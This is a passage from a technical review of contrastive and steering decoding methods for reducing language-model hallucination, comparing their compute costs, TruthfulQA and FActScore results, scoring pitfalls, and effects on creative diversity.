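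Yu and colleagues' alternative, PruneCD, gets the weaker prediction by running the model a second time with a few layers skipped. On average, 15.5 of that run's 25 most likely tokens were also in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.4 for DoLa's early predictions. The software batches the two runs, and generation took only 6% longer per token than greedy search. This supports the earlier calculation that a batched second branch adds little time for a single user.

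*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings for contrasting layers on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among settings that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than it made wrong. With a stronger contrast, one Qwen model kept 1% of its correct answers.

### Runs with and without the document

Context-aware decoding applies the same formula as VCD to two runs of the model, one with a document and one without it. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. LLaMA still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won. Suppose "Two" has a probability of 50% with the document and 80% without it, while "Three" has 40% and 10%. At α = 1, the formula gives "Two" a value of 0.31 and "Three" a value of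 1.6, so the answer changes to "Three".

The second run processes only the question and the answer:

tokens processed = document + 2 × question + 2 × answer

With a document of 1,000 tokens, a question of 20 and an answer of 100, context-aware decoding processes 1,240 tokens instead of 1,120, or about 11% more arithmetic. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes the method as twice as demanding as normal decoding, which overstates the arithmetic but is close to the running time. Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, measured 0.077 seconds per token instead of 0.042 on an RTX 3090, with the two runs done one after the other. As with M3ID, leaving the long input out of the second run doesn't avoid the second decode step.

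The evidence for this method is better than the evidence for VCD. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared it with greedy search on Llama-3-8B, so switching from sampling to greedy search can't explain the gains. For one-sentence news summaries, the score from FactKB, a classifier that judges whether a summary agrees with its source, rose from 47.6 to 67.2. On questions where the researchers had replaced the answer in the document with a different name, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%.

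The effect on detail is less clear. Xu tested eight models and raised α from 0 to 0.5. On summaries that answer medical questions, FactKB rose from 89.1 to 93.3, while ROUGE-1, which measures the words a summary shares with a human reference, fell from 29.1 to 27.9. On one set of news articles, both scores rose. A summary can score lower on ROUGE because it left out facts or because it expressed them in other words, so ROUGE is a poor substitute for a measure of recall.

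The method can also lower accuracy when the model would have used the document correctly anyway. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the larger FLAN-T5 model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) tries to prevent such losses by checking how far the two predictions differ and how confident they are, but it still needs the second run to calculate both.

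DeCoRe, Gema and colleagues' own method, keeps the document in both runs. In the second, it switches off "retrieval heads", which are attention heads that copy information from earlier text. The second run therefore needs a full prefill and its own cache for the whole document. DeCoRe strengthens the contrast when the model is uncertain.

Switching off 90 retrieval heads with DeCoRe raised Llama-3-8B's FactKB score from 47.6 to 66.1, but the share of requests in which the model followed every instruction, such as a minimum length, fell from 70.2% to 59.9%. The paper's main results use 90 heads for summaries and 10 for instructions, so an application that needs both would do worse than the paper reports. Switching off random heads instead raised FactKB to as much as 60.2, about two-thirds of the gain, although the results varied widely between selections. Much of the improvement may therefore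 not depend on finding the retrieval heads.

### Truth and informativeness

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, has separate scores for truth and informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. LLaMA-33B gave that answer when asked about the effects of red shoes. With DoLa, it wrote that red shoes make it harder to hide, which was rated informative but false.

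Suppose a model declines to comment on four questions out of ten, answers three correctly and answers three incorrectly. It scores 70% for truth and 60% for informativeness, but only 30% of its answers are both true and informative. Multiplying the two averages instead gives 42%. Chuang and colleagues' combined scores match the share of answers that are both true and informative, although their label suggests multiplication. Yu and colleagues' scores match the product, so the combined scores in the two papers are not comparable.

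The table shows the separate scores for DoLa. Gema and colleagues tested two ranges of layers, and the table uses the upper one.

| Source | Model | Truth, without → with DoLa | Informativeness, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% |
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% |
| Gema and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 80.7% → 80.8% | 63.9% → 62.7% |
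| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% → 79.1% | 42.0% → 66.5% |
| Ryu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% → 57.2% | 69.9% → 65.0% |
| Ryu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% → 58.4% | 60.9% → 55.0% |
| Ryu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 66.3% → 65.9% | 62.3% → 65.5% |

DoLa lowered LLaMA-33B's truth score, although Chuang and colleagues write that the method consistently improves truth. Refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2% of questions, so the model gave more correct answers and more false ones. Contrasting LLaMA-33B's predictions with those of LLaMA-7B instead raised the truth score to 81.5% and refusals to 62.7%.

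On the newer models, DoLa never raised the truth score by more than a fraction of a point. Yu and colleagues and Ryu and colleagues report conflicting informativeness results for the same model, but their baselines differ so much that they probably used different prompts or judges. DoLa's usual settings include a penalty for repeated words. If the prompt contains "I have no comment" and the penalty covers the prompt, the penalty alone could make refusals less likely. Running greedy search with the same penalty would test this.

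The judge can distort the scores too. In Gema and colleagues' test, Llama-3-70B declined to comment on 53.1% of questions, yet the judge rated 77.7% of its responses as informative. The separate scores for the questions it did answer imply that the judge rated about 60% of the refusals as informative. With DoLa, informativeness appeared to drop to 58.4% overall, but among actual answers it fell only from 97.9% to 97.3%.

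Leaving out refusals also changes the conclusion about DeCoRe. By the same figures, the share of all questions that received a true and informative answer rose from 34% to 38% on the 8-billion-parameter model but fell from 35% to 31% on the 70-billion-parameter model.

Inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method from 2023, is an example of how a gain on TruthfulQA can come with losses elsewhere. Its developers trained classifiers on labelled TruthfulQA answers to find attention heads and directions associated with truth. The method shifts the activations of those heads in those directions. Chuang and colleagues report that it raised LLaMA-7B's truth score from 30.4% to 49.1%.

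Gema and colleagues tested a version for Llama-3-8B with the shift built into the model's parameters, so it needs no extra computation per token. On TruthfulQA, truth rose from 80.7% to 87.5% and informativeness from 63.9% to 78.5%. Those results alone would make the model look more helpful, but its accuracy on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA fell from 56.6% to 48.4%, and the share of requests in which it followed every instruction fell from 70.2% to 52.3%. On Llama-3-70B, instruction following fell by less than one point, but truth fell by six points.

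### Supported facts and wanted facts

FActScore measures the precision of biographies by checking each claim against a reliable source, much as Lee and colleagues check captions. Measuring recall also requires a list of facts that the answer should contain.

Suppose a reader wants 20 specific facts about a scientist. Answer A makes 24 claims, 18 of which are supported and among those facts. Answer B makes 10 claims, 9 of which meet both conditions.

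| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 18 ÷ 24 = 75% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| Recall | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% | 9 ÷ 20 = 45% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

FActScore would give B the higher score, although B leaves out more than half of what the reader wanted. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also accounts for the importance of each fact, so leaving out a scientist's main discovery can lower the score more than leaving out a school they attended. On LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest precision of the models tested but the highest recall and F1.

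Ryu and colleagues use FActScore to compare decoding methods. DoLa barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's score (47.1 to 47.3) but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 40.7 to 28.6. Their own method, DESCAPE, uses beam search and penalises tokens that a small trained network rates as risky. It reached 67.2 on Llama-3.1-8B but gained less than one point on each of the other two models. In a pilot test with 100 examples, the same search scored 57.8 without the penalties and bonuses and 61.6 with them, so the search may account for much of the gain on Llama-3.1-8B. The main results don't include the number of facts per biography, so readers can't tell whether precision rose because the model wrote less.

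Precision falls as text answers get longer, as it does in image captions, but the cause may differ. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) concludes that models mainly exhaust their reliable knowledge. The amount of preceding text had little effect on the precision of new text. For images, Min and colleagues reduced errors by shortening the context. If the text result holds more widely, a decoding method that only weakens the influence of earlier sentences would help less with long factual answers than with captions.

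Checking such answers also takes time. The same paper reports that SAFE, a checker that looks up claims with Google Search, takes 28 minutes per answer, so large tests of many methods and settings are slow.

### Diversity and creative writing

A method that favours safe words might also make stories or ideas more alike. To test this, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, ran five models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on programming problems and three of them on stories. For programs, they measured the share of a solution's techniques that didn't appear in any of about 30 human solutions. To score stories, they multiplied the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences.

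DoLa lowered the story score by about 8% on the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, and by 2% to 3% on the 8-billion version and on Mistral-7B. An 8% drop would lower the example score from 0.84 to 0.77. The program scores mostly fell by 0.5% to 2.5%. DoLa had little effect on whether programs were correct or whether stories were coherent and followed their instructions.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that DoLa subtracts early layers that contribute to creativity. They trained simple classifiers to predict creative programs from the activations, which worked better on early layers. But the plausibility constraint is a simpler explanation. It excluded unlikely tokens from DoLa's output, while the baseline sampled from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1. This difference alone would make DoLa's wording less varied, so the experiment needs a run with the constraint but without the contrast.

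The measures are also narrow. A program can score highly for new techniques even if it doesn't work, and longer stories tend to repeat more word sequences. Ryu and colleagues have not tested DESCAPE on creative tasks and recommend switching it on only when facts matter.

Chain of verification increased diversity in most of the same tests, by 5% to 8% for stories from the two LLaMA models. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers them and then revises, so it generates far more text than with DoLa. Ryu and colleagues found that Self-Refine, which also revises drafts, took 7.2 times the normal time per token.

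### Gaps compared with image captions

Wang and colleagues note that research on decoding covers text more fully than images. However, there is less evidence about lost detail for text than for images. Captioning tests can compare every method with the same list of objects in a photograph, but most open questions have no such list, and summary tests often rely on ROUGE.

Two critiques compared contrastive methods with matched noise, a constant shift and the constraint alone, but they tested only vision-language models. The closest equivalent on text is DeCoRe's comparison with random heads, which reproduced much of the method's gain on summaries. The estimates of how many true mentions are lost for each false one removed also come only from captions. To repeat them for biographies, researchers would need to publish the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer, with and without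 the method, as well as precision.
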